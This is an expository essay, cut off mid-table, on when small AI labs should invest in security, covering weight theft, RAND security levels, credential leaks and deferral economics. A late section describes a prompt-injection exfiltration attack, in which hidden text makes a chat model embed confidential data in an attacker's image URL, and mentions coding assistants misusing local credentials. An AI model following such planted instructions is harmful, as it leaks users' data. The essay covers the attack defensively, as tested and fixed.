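# Security in small, fast-growing AI labs and the cost of putting it off

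## What a small AI lab has to protect, and who does the protecting

Information security means keeping an organisation's secrets, systems and data from people who have no right to them, and keeping those systems running. At an AI company, it covers the models, the methods behind them, the data customers hand over and the expensive machines everything runs on.

A small lab is an organisation of a few to about 200 people that trains, adapts or tests AI models and has little or no dedicated security staff. If it grows, it will eventually have to hire such staff, but people disagree about when. Deferral means leaving security work or hiring, deliberately or not, until the lab is larger. It saves money and attention now but may lead to greater losses later, depending first of all on what the lab has that others would want.

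### What the lab holds

The most obvious asset is the model weights, the numbers that training produces. Whoever copies them can run the model.

Arcee AI, a San Francisco company, shows how a very small organisation comes to own something of this kind. VentureBeat put its staff at 30 and its total funding at just under $50 million. In six months it trained four models, the largest of them Trinity Large, for $20 million. That figure is Arcee's own and covers compute, salaries, data, storage and operations, according to the company statement in Interconnects' *Arcee AI goes all in on open models*, an interview with its leaders. (VentureBeat assigns the whole sum to a single 33-day training run. Arcee's breakdown seems the safer one to use.)

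The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) confirms that Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters. The model card for Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview* shows them loaded in a 16-bit format, which uses two bytes each, so the weights take up about 800 gigabytes. They would fit on a one-terabyte drive, and a steady connection of one gigabit per second could transfer them out of the building in under two hours. The smallest model in the family has 6 billion parameters, which take up 12 gigabytes at the same precision and would transfer in about a minute and a half.

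The weights file is small because it is all that training leaves behind. The lab spends its money on weeks of processor time, data and researchers, and a thief avoids all of those expenses. RAND, an American policy research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that someone who holds the weights needs only machines to run them on and knowledge of the model's architecture, part of which may be recoverable from the weights. RAND also said that size gives some protection, since the largest models take up terabytes and a lab can more easily notice or block a transfer that big. A small lab gets less of this protection because its files are smaller and quite possibly nobody is watching the outgoing traffic.

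Arcee published its weights, so nobody has any reason to steal them now. Its case is good evidence about cost and size, but it provides no evidence about theft. A lab that plans to sell access to an unreleased model still has weights worth stealing.

Much of what makes a model good is outside the weights file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic insights as the new techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Examples include a new architecture, a better way of cleaning data, or a trick that makes the finished model cheaper to run. The paper cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

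A lab can keep weights on a few servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine an insight that way, because the insight is in the code, a design document, a chat thread and the heads of the people who found it. Some of the most valuable insights can be explained in a few sentences, and experts whom RAND consulted worried about casual talk at parties. Stolen weights give a thief one model that works immediately, while a stolen training method improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to train them. A thief without those would probably do best to sell the method to someone who has them.

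A lab's training code needs protecting because it contains many of the lab's insights in working form, and because an intruder who can change it can damage the next model without stealing anything.

Pilot customers give the lab documents or records so that it can fit a model to their needs. This data belongs to the customers, so a leak creates a problem for them as well as for the lab.

A small lab also has to protect its rented computing power. Arcee, for example, trained Trinity Large on 2,048 GPUs with an outside firm as its compute partner. An intruder who controlled a lab's compute account could run jobs at the lab's expense, wreck a training run, or read whatever weights the machines were using.

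Finally, a small lab has to protect its credentials, the passwords, keys and tokens that give a person or program access to a system. It has many for its size because it rents or buys nearly everything from other firms. For its *Exposure Report* of November 2025, Wiz searched GitHub, where programmers store and share code, for working credentials from companies on the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI firms. It checked deleted copies, old versions and employees' personal pages as well as the companies' official ones. It found verified leaks at 65% of the firms it examined. The smallest firm with a leak had 14 members in its GitHub organisation and no public code. At another, one leaked token gave access to about 1,000 private models.

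Wiz sells security products, the list includes large firms such as Anthropic, and a leaked key doesn't prove that anyone used it. But the study does show that a company with few people and no public code can still have leaks. Wiz also found no leak at a company with 28 members and 60 public code repositories, so small organisations can avoid this failure.

### Who might come for it

Opportunists look for weaknesses in any system they can reach on the internet, no matter who owns it. Criminal groups want money, which they get through extortion or by selling what they steal. Competitors want the lab's model or methods. Insiders have legitimate access and either misuse it themselves or are used by someone else. States may want any of these things, and the strongest have the resources for almost any means of getting them.

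RAND sorted attacks into five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and paired each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that should withstand it.

| Pair | The attack | The defence |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | An amateur with several days and up to $1,000 | Likely stops amateurs, mostly with standard products and settings |
| OC2, SL2 | One capable professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | Likely stops most professional opportunists, by doing the basics everywhere without gaps |
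| OC3, SL3 | Ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Likely stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders, by shrinking the number of people and programs that can reach the weights |
| OC4, SL4 | A hundred specialists with a year, up to $10 million and a state behind them | Likely stops most standard operations by leading state agencies, by isolating the weights |
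| OC5, SL5 | A thousand specialists with years and up to $1 billion | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations of the strongest states |

The grades describe operations, so the same organisation can appear at several of them. A skilled criminal group that sends one fraudulent email to a huge number of people is running a cheap operation, even if it is capable of more. States may also attack small targets. RAND points out that an agency which already owns the tools and infrastructure pays far less for one more attack than the cost of building them would suggest.

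RAND's security levels don't cover insiders until SL3, and RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. Most small labs could hope to reach only about SL2 early on, and in a company of 25, a large share of the staff may have access to everything.

In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the scheme to algorithmic insights. They kept the five attacker grades and added five insight security levels, each of which builds on the weight-security level of the same number. They also added six attack vectors to the 38 in the 2024 report on weights, for a total of 44 across nine categories. Most of the new ones involve people and screens more than software. They include drawing a researcher out in conversation, recruiting a former employee, and reading a laptop over someone's shoulder.

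The most relevant finding for small labs is that experts judged several attack routes feasible even for an amateur at OC1, the bottom of the scale. These include exposed credentials, wrong settings, former employees, tampered open-source software and social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). They work mainly because the defender has made a mistake, and the remedies are routine. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard the first two insight levels as ordinary good practice with little operational burden, and expect noticeable friction from the third level on. Their main principle is compartmentalisation, which means limiting each person to the insights their work requires. At the second level, it is an informal habit of sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, which even a lab with three teams can manage.

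These scales rest largely on expert judgement, drawn from 32 interviews for the report on weights and 20 participants for the one on insights. RAND presents the levels as a rough calibration, not a standard that a company could certify itself against. It also had the developers of the most advanced models in mind, and its ratings of what attackers can do assume that the victim already has SL1 defences, which a lab in its first months may not. In the 2024 work, the experts agreed much more closely about weak attackers than about states, so the scales are most reliable at the lower levels, where a small lab has to start.

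They also don't establish which attackers a given lab should worry about. Working that out requires a separate estimate of the lab's threat exposure, which is how likely particular attackers are to try to harm it and succeed, and how much it would lose if they did.

### What the work consists of

A lab's attack surface is all the accounts, machines, suppliers and people through which an attacker could get in. Looking after it involves at least the following:

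- Devices: encrypting laptops, keeping their software up to date, and being able to wipe one that somebody leaves on a train.
- Accounts: giving each person a separate login with a second factor, and putting services behind single sign-on, one managed login for all of an organisation's services, which an administrator can switch off centrally.
- Cloud permissions: deciding which people and programs may read the weights, start a training job or delete a backup, and allowing each of them no more than it needs.
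- Suppliers: checking the firms that hold the lab's data or run its machines, and the outside code that its engineers build on.
- Monitoring: keeping records of who opened or copied what, and having somebody actually look at them.
- Incident response: settling in advance who takes the call, who can cut off access and who tells the customers.
- Staff vetting: checking people before they get access to sensitive things, and taking that access away when they leave.

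RAND puts simple versions of most of these in SL1, including multifactor authentication, single sign-on, access logs, basic training for new staff and basic incident response. SL2 adds supplier reviews, mandatory outside testing and qualified people available at all times. Formal screening of new hires starts at SL3.

None of the early items is difficult. An engineer can turn on a second login factor for a small company in an afternoon. But the work recurs with every new employee, supplier and cluster, and somebody has to remember it each time.

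Before a lab hires security staff, the work tends to fall to people whose existing jobs are closest to it. The engineer who set up the cluster controls the cloud permissions because she wrote them. Whoever runs operations buys the laptops and opens the accounts. A founder signs the supplier contracts and answers customers' security questions. The cloud provider guards the data centre, and commercial products handle much of the rest. RAND thinks relying on commercial products is the right approach at SL1, where a company that builds its own security tools is more likely to introduce vulnerabilities than to fix them.

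Monitoring and incident response are the security tasks most likely to have no owner, since nothing visibly breaks on a day when nobody does them. Wiz ran into a similar problem when it tried to warn some of the world's best-known private AI companies about the credentials it had found. Almost half of its warnings failed to reach the company or got no reply, and many of the companies had no official channel for such reports. A lab of 25 people, all with other jobs, would be doing well if it even matched these companies, and it could hardly promise the constant coverage that SL2 requires.

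### An invented lab, and three views of when it should start

The calculations here use an invented lab because real companies rarely publish enough numbers. The lab has 25 people and expects to have 150 in twelve months. It rents its GPUs, holds data from two pilot customers, and has one unreleased model that cost $15 million to train. Nobody on the staff works on security full time.

The $15 million is not extravagant for a company of this size, given what Arcee spent with 30 people. The growth makes the case awkward, because the lab has to add more than ten people a month. Even if nobody leaves, five out of six employees at the end of the year will have been there for less than twelve months. Each new hire will need a laptop, accounts and some access to the model.

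There are three main views about when a small AI lab should begin serious security work. One is that it should wait until the company is established, because a young company is far more likely to fail from a shortage of money or customers than from a breach. Another is that it should start in the first months, while there are few systems and habits to change and changing them is easy. The third is that it should start when it holds something a capable attacker would want badly enough to try to steal, regardless of the lab's age or headcount.

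## The case for waiting until the company is established

Most startups give security a low priority, and Jeffrey Ladish thinks this is rational from the company's own point of view. Ladish helped build the information security team at Anthropic and later became director of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do in attacks. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, an April 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, he argued that a startup is more likely to fail because it never finds a product people want than because somebody breaks into its systems. Startups often run out of money and close, whereas a company that suffers a break-in usually apologises, repairs the damage and carries on.

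Suppose the invented lab of 25 people could buy a security programme for $0.6 million a year. Suppose also that it faces an 11% chance of a breach each year, that the programme would remove three quarters of that risk, and that one breach in ten would close the company. All of these are assumptions, and the last is the shakiest. On these numbers, the programme would lower the lab's chance of closing in a given year by about 0.8 of a percentage point. The founders may think that spending the same money on the engineers who finish the product would lower the chance of running out of money by two points. If so, they should spend it on the engineers, provided survival is all they care about.

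Ladish offered no figures for either kind of failure, so his claim rests on experience. The part about surviving a breach has some support. In *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) studied four companies that had suffered major breaches: the retailers Target and Neiman Marcus, the security firm RSA and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Such breaches often hurt a company's earnings significantly that year, but they usually had no significant long-term effect, for example on the share price. Senior executives often changed after a breach, so managers may have had more to fear than shareholders did.

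These are weak grounds for confidence about a company of 25 people. Target alone had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on security in the years before its breach, and a company with that much money can absorb large losses. The researchers also picked cases with extensive public records, including testimony to Congress and filings with the US financial regulator. A startup that closed quietly after a theft would have left no such record.

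Ladish applied the same reasoning to AI companies. He thought OpenAI could still be very successful if someone stole the weights of GPT-4, then its leading model. The thieves could offer a competing product at once, but OpenAI would train the next model, and the thieves would need OpenAI's source code and engineers to keep up. This is plausible for OpenAI. The invented lab also has its engineers, but it has only one model and may not have the money to train a second.

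The two ways of failing are also more connected than the argument implies. Ladish advised people to be more suspicious of new software from a startup than of software from a big company with an established security team. A pilot customer who follows that advice may refuse to sign, or leave after a leak. If the lab then closed for lack of customers, nobody would count it among the companies that failed because of a breach.

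### Getting to market first

Ladish's argument would apply to almost any new business. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson gave a further reason for technology companies to hurry. He thought that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does.

He picked out three features of markets for information technology. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it, as with a telephone network. The first copy costs a lot to make and further copies cost very little, so price competition pushes revenue towards zero. Customers who have built their work around a product find it expensive to leave. Together, these features tend to produce markets in which one firm takes nearly everything, so it is extremely important to get in early.

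A company in such a market also has to win over the developers who build on its product, and compulsory security makes their work harder. Anderson used this to explain the weak security of Windows 95 and 98. He summed up the approach people attributed to Microsoft as "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". He considered this approach perfectly rational in many such markets, though cynics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

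Only part of this applies to a small AI lab. Costs are similar in that most of the money goes into the first copy of a model, although every answer the lab sells still uses rented computing power. Lock-in is probably weaker, because a customer who sends text to one company's model and gets text back can often try another company's model without rebuilding much.

A more serious difference is that Anderson was mainly explaining why companies sell insecure products, where much of the harm falls on the people who use them. That applies to the pilot customers' data, because the customers would bear part of the loss from a leak, but not to the weights, which belong to the lab. If being first is worth so much, the lab has more to lose by leaving the model unprotected, because a rival who copies it takes some of that value away. Anderson's account is a good reason to postpone security work that would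 delay a launch by months, but not to skip something as quick as a second login factor.

### Why delay can be worth money

So far, the case for waiting has been that a young company has better uses for its money. In 2003, Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn made an economic argument that delay can also be valuable in itself, even to a company that could afford to start now. Gordon and colleagues restated and extended the model behind it in a 2015 report.

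They argue first that companies often treat a security investment as a choice between now and never, when they could make much of it later. Such a company has what economists call a real option, the opportunity but not the obligation to make, postpone or abandon an investment. Investing today uses up the option, and the company should count that loss as one of the costs.

The option to wait is worth more when the company is less sure what the investment will bring. Waiting gives the company a chance to learn more and avoid a bad outcome, but it gains nothing from this if every plausible outcome is good, because it would invest anyway. The option is also worth more when the spending is hard to reverse. A company that could resell its security equipment for what it paid would have no reason to wait, because it could invest now and recover its money if the equipment proved unnecessary. Gordon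 and colleagues consider that extreme case unlikely.

The case for waiting depends on uncertainty, and the benefit of security spending is very uncertain because it is mostly losses that don't happen, which nobody can observe directly. Companies also behave as the theory predicts. The breached companies in the case studies raised their security spending immediately and significantly. Target, for instance, announced that it would speed up a planned investment of about $100 million in chip-enabled cards and card readers. But a company that had been careless would have done the same, so this behaviour doesn't show that the earlier delay was wise.

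The model's own example is also much less radical than waiting until the company is established. An imaginary firm called GLL has tentatively budgeted $2.5 million for next year's security, but $1.5 million of that is already earmarked for basic security, so the firm could hold back at most $1 million. Gordon and colleagues' 2015 paper was about how to reduce deferral, and they were not recommending it as a general policy.

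### Letting attackers find the weak point

A company may also be sure that attackers will come but not know where they will get in. Böhme and Moore (2010) described a model of this problem, the iterated weakest link, that they had presented the year before.

In the model, a defender has something valuable and faces several possible threats. It can block each threat with a matching defence, and it knows what the defences cost. It has also ranked the threats by how much it expects each one to cost an attacker, but some of those guesses are wrong. In each round, the defender chooses which threats to block. The attacker, who knows the true costs, then carries out the cheapest attack still open if it is profitable. After an attack, the defender knows its weakest link and can fix it before the next round.

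Something similar happened to British banks when they introduced chip and PIN cards. Fraud in shops fell, as the banks had expected, but they hadn't foreseen how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases made without the card present. Many banks then began giving customers devices that check PINs for online purchases too.

Böhme and Moore compared a defender who can choose defences only once with one who can add more in later rounds. Their example has 25 threats. The cheapest is expected to cost an attacker $15,000, and each further threat $1,000 more than the last. A successful attack costs the defender $25,000. The level of uncertainty measures how far the attacker's true costs differ from the expected ones.

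| Level of uncertainty | Defences with one chance to choose | Rounds with an attack | Initial defences with later chances | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

At level 1, a defender that can add defences later starts with fewer and suffers more attacks than one with only one chance to choose them. But it wastes less money on blocking attacks that would never have come, and its return on security spending is 52.8% rather than 31.2%. So a sensible policy may let some attacks succeed. At levels 4 and 8, a defender with only one chance is so unsure what to block that it blocks nothing, while being able to react later gives a defender a reason to protect itself.

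This supports starting small more than it supports starting with nothing. Even at the highest uncertainty in the table, the best plan begins with three defences. The figures are hypothetical, so three is not a recommendation for labs, but it would be hard to get a starting number of zero from this model for a defender who can act more than once.

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) made a stronger case for reacting. Their defender has a fixed budget and at first knows nothing about the routes an attacker could take. Whenever an attacker uses a route, the defender gradually moves money there from routes that nobody has attacked. They proved that the attacker's average profit approaches what it would be against the best fixed plan, even one made with advance knowledge of every weakness. This strong result does not hold for a defender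 who moves the whole budget to the site of the latest attack. It also assumes that the defender has a security budget, which a lab that puts off security may not have.

### Two years at the invented lab

A small calculation shows what waiting can and can't achieve. The invented lab doesn't know whether its yearly risk of a breach is 2% or 20%. The two are equally likely, which gives the 11% average used earlier. A breach would cost $9 million. The security programme costs $0.6 million a year and removes 75% of the risk. The lab looks two years ahead and values a dollar next year the same as a dollar now.

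If the true risk is 20%, the programme prevents an expected loss of 0.20 × 0.75 × $9 million, or $1.35 million a year. After paying for the programme, the lab is $0.75 million better off. If the true risk is 2%, the programme prevents only 0.02 × 0.75 × $9 million, or $0.135 million, and the lab is $0.465 million worse off. Since the lab doesn't know which is true, a year of the programme is worth the average of the two results, which is (0.75 − 0.465) ÷ 2, or $0.1425 million.

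The lab has four plans to compare. The values are in millions of dollars, measured against doing nothing in either year.

| Plan | Year one | Year two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit now to both years | 0.1425 | 0.1425 | 0.285 |
| Wait a year, learn the true risk, then decide | 0 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, then start | 0 | 0.1425 | 0.1425 |
| Start now, learn the true risk, stop if it is low | 0.1425 | 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 | 0.5175 |

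Waiting and learning is worth $90,000 more than a two-year commitment. The lab gives up $142,500 of expected benefit in the first year, but it gains an even chance of avoiding a programme that would waste $465,000 in the second, an expected saving of $232,500.

If the lab learns nothing while it waits, waiting is worth half as much as committing. If the lab can start now and stop later, it gets the first year's protection and still avoids the wasted second year, so that plan is better than every other one in the table.

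Waiting looks better if a breach would cost less. If the loss would be below about $7.3 million, the first year of the programme no longer pays for itself on average, and a lab that will learn its risk anyway should wait even if it could stop the programme at any time. By Ladish's argument, a company that is going to close anyway has less to lose, so founders who see a one-in-three chance of closing for other reasons might count a $9 million loss as only $6 million. Waiting would then be worth $0.15 million, starting with the freedom to stop would be worth $0.045 million, and committing to both years would lose $0.21 million.

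At the original $9 million, though, the case for waiting holds only if the spending is hard to undo, the lab can survive the losses, and it learns about its risk while it waits. People who favour an earlier start have replies to all three points.

### How well the conditions hold

A lab can undo much of its early security spending. It can cancel a software subscription or end a contract with an outside adviser, and the simplest measures cost almost nothing. Permanent staff are harder to let go, and the lab can't recover the weeks its engineers spend rebuilding a cluster around tighter permissions. In the calculation, starting now is still better than waiting unless stopping the programme after a year costs more than $285,000. That is nearly half the programme's annual budget, and a lab that relied on subscriptions and short contracts would probably pay much less to stop.

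Models of security investment differ on whether a defender should wait when spending is hard to undo. In Gordon and colleagues' model, irreversible spending is a reason to wait. But when Böhme and Moore added sunk costs (money that the defender can't recover) to their model, the defender bought more protection at the start, at least when uncertainty was moderate. This is probably because a defence bought early has more rounds in which to pay for itself. Barth and colleagues' model instead requires reversible spending, because its reactive defender has to be able to move its budget around without penalty. A lab therefore can't simply combine the three models' conclusions. Delay may also be hard to undo, since some security work becomes more difficult to add as a company grows.

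The condition that losses be survivable is harder to meet than it looks. In Böhme and Moore's example, an asset worth $1 million returns 5%, or $50,000. A successful attack costs half of that return, so the owner still makes money after an attack. Barth and colleagues assume that no single attack is catastrophic, and they give stolen credit card numbers as an example of a loss that is regrettable but doesn't end a business. A lab can't recall copied weights the way a bank can replace a stolen card.

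Fairly small changes in the loss from a breach would change the result for the invented lab. If a breach would cost more than $10 million, committing to both years is better than waiting and learning, even with no way to stop. Above $40 million, the programme pays for itself at a risk of only 2%, so nothing the lab could learn about its risk would justify waiting. The loss from a theft could be smaller than the $15 million spent on training, because the lab keeps its own copy and methods improve so fast that any model soon loses value. It could also be larger if investors were counting on the model for the next round of funding.

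An average also doesn't show what a breach does to a company with little money in the bank. A lab that waits through its first year has an 11% chance of a breach in that year, compared with 2.75% with the programme. If the lab has less than $9 million and can't raise more, a breach closes it, and the loss is the company's entire value. Founders who accept Ladish's view that survival comes first should be especially reluctant to take that risk, unless they think the money would buy more safety elsewhere.

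Of these conditions, a small lab is least likely to meet the one about learning its true risk. With the figures above, waiting is as good as committing only if the lab has at least a 61% chance of discovering that risk within the year. Seeing whether a breach happens is not enough. Suppose the lab would notice any breach, and the first year passes without one. That is likely whether the risk is 2% or 20%, so the chance that the risk is 20% falls only from 50% to about 45%, and the programme is still worth buying. Because it is also worth buying after a breach, waiting is worth no more to this lab than to one that learns nothing. The lab might also miss a breach. Ladish told Filan that a company with a really good attacker inside its systems may never know, and a lab that keeps no watch could miss a much less skilled one.

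There are quicker ways to learn than waiting for a breach. *The Days Before Zero Day* (2016) extends the iterated weakest link model to the period before a company releases its software. The defender can spend money on secure engineering, which makes it less uncertain about where the weaknesses are and makes attacks more expensive. Some early security work therefore produces the information the lab would have been waiting for. Another way is to learn from other companies' experience, as Gordon and colleagues recommend. When companies share what they know about attacks, each is less uncertain, so the option to wait loses value and investing sooner makes sense. Their survey found that larger firms take a more active part in such sharing than smaller ones do, so a small lab would probably have to make an effort to join in.

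The calculation also treats the risk as a fixed chance, although attackers choose their targets. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds a rational attacker to a related model, by Gordon and Loeb, of how much to spend on security. It finds that the original model generally sets spending too low in that case. This finding concerns the amount of spending, not its timing, but a lab known to be undefended could face the same problem while it waits.

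The hypothetical lab also expects to be six times as large after its year of waiting, and it may have a more valuable model by then. Even a perfect estimate of the first year's risk would describe a much smaller company than the one deciding what to do in the second year.

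## The case for starting in the first months

A lab that starts early makes its security choices while it is buying its first laptops and opening its first accounts. Supporters of this approach think it takes little extra money or effort at that stage, because the lab has to choose laptops and a way of logging in anyway.

Nova DasSarma made such choices at Anthropic, where she was lead systems architect and looked after the computing infrastructure and its security. She described them in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, in March 2022, when Anthropic was a year or two old. One of her main worries was that criminals, states or insiders would steal the weights.

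### How Anthropic set itself up

DasSarma's first recommendation was for the company to own its hardware and use a single type, such as centrally managed MacBooks. An administrator can then make sure every disk is encrypted, so a thief can't read the data on a stolen laptop, and can restrict which programs people install and which websites they visit. A company without Windows machines is also unaffected by attacks on Windows.

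Separate work machines help too. DasSarma imagined buying a soft toy online and getting an infected Word document from the seller. If she opened it on her personal computer, the attacker would still have to find a way into her work laptop. If everyone uses the same kind of work machine, one flaw exposes everybody at once, but a small team has only one kind of machine to fix.

Anthropic also used single sign-on, which DasSarma suggests to every organisation, along with a password manager. People who need passwords for many services tend to reuse them, so a thief who gets one from a poorly secured website can try it everywhere else.

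A login check at every step is less familiar. Companies used to trust any machine on the office network, so people could open shared files without logging in again, and so could an intruder who got onto the network. DasSarma pointed out that the intruder doesn't need to trick anyone important, only someone in operations or a security guard who connects to the company wifi. She preferred an approach Google calls BeyondCorp, in which the company trusts no network and every service checks each user's identity, wherever they are, so an intruder gains very little by getting onto the wifi.

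Anthropic began during the pandemic with a remote-work policy, and DasSarma thought this had helped. When all staff work from home networks, there is no office network to trust, so services have to check identities from the start. A lab that begins in an office can get the same result by trusting its own wifi no more than a café's. That takes more discipline, because when a login check annoys someone, the easy fix is to exempt the office. But DasSarma didn't think remote work would always be best. She expected physical security to become quite important, and wouldn't have been surprised if Anthropic eventually had to restrict remote access to its models.

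She advised limiting who can access the weights directly and watching for odd requests. If everyone works in San Francisco and somebody tries to open the files from Omaha, software should raise an alert. Limiting access leaves an attacker fewer people worth tricking or bribing, and the alert may catch a theft before it finishes. Location is a less reliable signal at a remote lab, where an employee may really be in Omaha, so watching for unusually large downloads might work better there.

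Training also leaves behind checkpoints, saved copies of the model from earlier stages. DasSarma recommended encrypting the unused ones and moving them to cold storage, cheap cloud storage where retrieving a file takes several hours. The lab can set an alarm for unexpected retrievals, so it has those hours to react. This doesn't protect the model the lab is working on now, because researchers need it every day.

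DasSarma described company devices, identity checks and single sign-on as part of Anthropic's practice. She offered the limits on weights and the cold storage as general advice, and didn't say how far Anthropic followed it. She gave no costs and no record of attacks that failed. Anthropic was also better off than most small labs. It had rented two floors of offices that it hadn't filled, and it was already recruiting security engineers for what later became a full team. But most of these measures take a decision and some configuration, which a poorer lab can manage too.

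### Latacora's claim that small companies now need more

Attackers have gained much better AI tools since 2022. Latacora, a company that sells security services to startups, thinks young companies therefore need to do more about security, and sooner. In *Slopportunity knocks*, a June post on the company's blog, Shonaldmann (2026) claimed that measures a company might once have adopted when it reached 50, 100 or even 200 staff are now probably necessary for a startup with a handful of employees.

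The reasons come from break-ins that Latacora has helped to deal with. It used to see attacks begin days after someone published a working demonstration of a software flaw, and now it often sees them begin within hours. Attackers can build perfect copies of login pages to collect both the password and the second-factor code. Thieves used to sell stolen credentials, which gave the victim some time to change them, but now they often use them almost immediately. Once inside, attackers use AI agents to move between systems faster than human defenders can follow.

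The company's own AI tools add another risk. Coding assistants can often read every file on a laptop, including files that contain passwords, and a malicious web page may cause them to misuse what they find. They can also do damage through their own mistakes.

Latacora earns money when startups take security seriously, and the post contains no counts of attacks or victims. The companies that call for help after a break-in are also unrepresentative. Better evidence is needed to establish how much cheaper attacks on small companies have become. However, a startup could adopt most of the measures Shonaldmann recommends without paying Latacora anything.

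Several of these measures go beyond what DasSarma described. The most useful is probably replacing six-digit codes with a physical security key or a passkey (a login secret held on a device). Each works only with the website it was registered for, so an attacker who sets up a fake login page gets nothing usable. DasSarma also recommended physical keys, and advised people to own two and keep the spare somewhere safe.

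A lab can also wait two or three days before installing a newly published software package. Other people usually discover malicious packages quickly and get them taken down, and Shonaldmann thinks the delay would have prevented most of the incidents Latacora has seen that began with a tampered package. But the same post recommends installing security fixes as fast as possible, and a fix is also a newly published package. A lab that adopts both rules needs an exception for fixes to known flaws and someone to decide when it applies.

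Shonaldmann also advises companies to:

- keep working passwords and keys out of files on laptops, and load them from a password manager when a program needs them
- approve browser extensions and connected apps before anyone installs them, because many can read almost everything their user sees
- stop making everyone an administrator, and give those who need the power a separate account for it
- run software that detects malware on laptops, and pay an outside service to watch its alerts, since a startup can't do so day and night

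Trail of Bits, another security firm, likewise recommends separate administrator accounts and limits on outside apps in its minimum plan for companies that use Google's office software.

### Official advice for young technology companies

Intelligence agencies, which have nothing to sell, also want startups to begin early. In October 2024, the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, launched shared guidance called Secure Innovation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote the original with the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which is part of the domestic intelligence service MI5. Each of the five countries now has its own version, according to NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups*.

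NPSA and NCSC's *Secure Innovation* (2023) advises founders on measures they can take "from day one". It says a board member should be responsible for security. The company should identify the assets it could not survive without, put barriers around them, and give access only to people who need it. It should keep backups separate from the main system, so that an attacker who encrypts or destroys one can't reach the other. The minimum for any organisation includes firewalls, antivirus software, prompt updates, a second login factor for important accounts, and a way to lock or wipe a lost phone.

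The agencies admit that a small company can't protect everything against every threat. They also leave some work until later, putting their advice on screening new recruits, training staff and preparing for incidents under the heading of growth, when a company "may no longer be able to rely primarily on personal relationships to ensure trust". The invented lab has more or less reached that point.

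Britain's NPSA and NCSC say that strong foundations will make security more effective and less costly as a business grows. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Quick Start Guide* (2024) similarly promises that an early start will save startups time and stress later. None of the three agencies gives figures. They also have their own reason to favour an early start, because their job is to protect their countries' technology and the company pays for most of what they recommend.

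Some of the help is cheap, however. The British agencies offer a free questionnaire for technology companies of up to 50 people. It has 25 questions and takes 5 to 10 minutes, according to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*. Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews* provide more detailed advice. An approved professional visits the company and reports on its weaknesses. A review costs £3,000, of which the company pays £500, but this doesn't cover the work of following the advice. AI companies with fewer than 250 people can apply, and the current round closes at the end of January 2027.

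Funders can make some of this compulsory. ARIA, a British research funder, requires the companies it supports to take reasonable account of the Secure Innovation guidance. The American version, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*, suggests that investors write security requirements into their funding agreements, because struggling startups may find security hard to prioritise. That version is no longer updated and is available only as an archived web page.

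### One startup's experience

In *Security by Design Principles for AI Startups* (2026), Krog, Hvass and colleagues from the Alexandra Institute, a Danish research organisation, followed Hipako, a startup whose software uses AI to automate compliance work. They think considering security from the design stage onwards helps startups find risks sooner and avoid costly re-engineering.

They illustrate this with one flaw. An attacker hides an instruction in text that the AI will read, telling it to end its answer with a link to an image on the attacker's website and to put confidential information in the image's address. When the chat window tries to load the image, it sends that address, including the confidential information, to the attacker. Hipako suspected that its product might have this flaw. The researchers confirmed it with garak, a free testing tool, and the fix was to stop the chat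 window from loading images from other websites. This was a small change to a young product, but the researchers didn't measure how much work it would have taken later.

The study also gives some support to people who would rather wait. One of Hipako's founders has a strong background in cybersecurity and considers secure design ordinary good engineering, but he still said, "No one pays you for having the best secure product". Ladish makes a similar point, that a startup first needs a product people want.

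Hipako's customers asked whether the company supplying the underlying model could read their data, and the founders considered how easy each supplier would be to explain to customers. A startup may therefore need convincing answers about security before it has made many sales.

Krog and colleagues also tried a method for listing threats to AI systems in workshops with Hipako and a second startup. Hipako's developer, who had done such work before, quickly discarded the parts that didn't apply. The other team had no security experience and at first found the method complex, but a tool that suggested threats automatically helped them get started. The researchers recommend starting small and expanding later. They also found that teams usually discover the right level of security as they go along. This is closer to the approach of Böhme and Moore's defender, who starts with a few defences and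 adds more, than to making a complete plan on the first day.

This is a study of one company that builds on other firms' models, with a brief look at another. It contains little about protecting weights.

### A baseline for a team of 5 to 25

A small team can follow most of this advice without hiring a security specialist. The table gives a version for the invented lab at its present size of 25. Figures marked ≈ are estimates and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The retrieval time for cold storage comes from DasSarma, and the package delay comes from Shonaldmann.

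| Measure | Hours to set up | Cost | Friction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company laptops of one type, centrally managed | ≈35 | ≈$3,000 a year, plus the laptops | Low: people can't install just anything |
| Single sign-on and a password manager | ≈20 | ≈$5,000 a year | Very low: fewer passwords to remember |
| Two security keys each | ≈15 | ≈$2,500 once | Low, until somebody loses one |
| A login check at every service | ≈20 | Little extra | Low: people have to log in again now and then |
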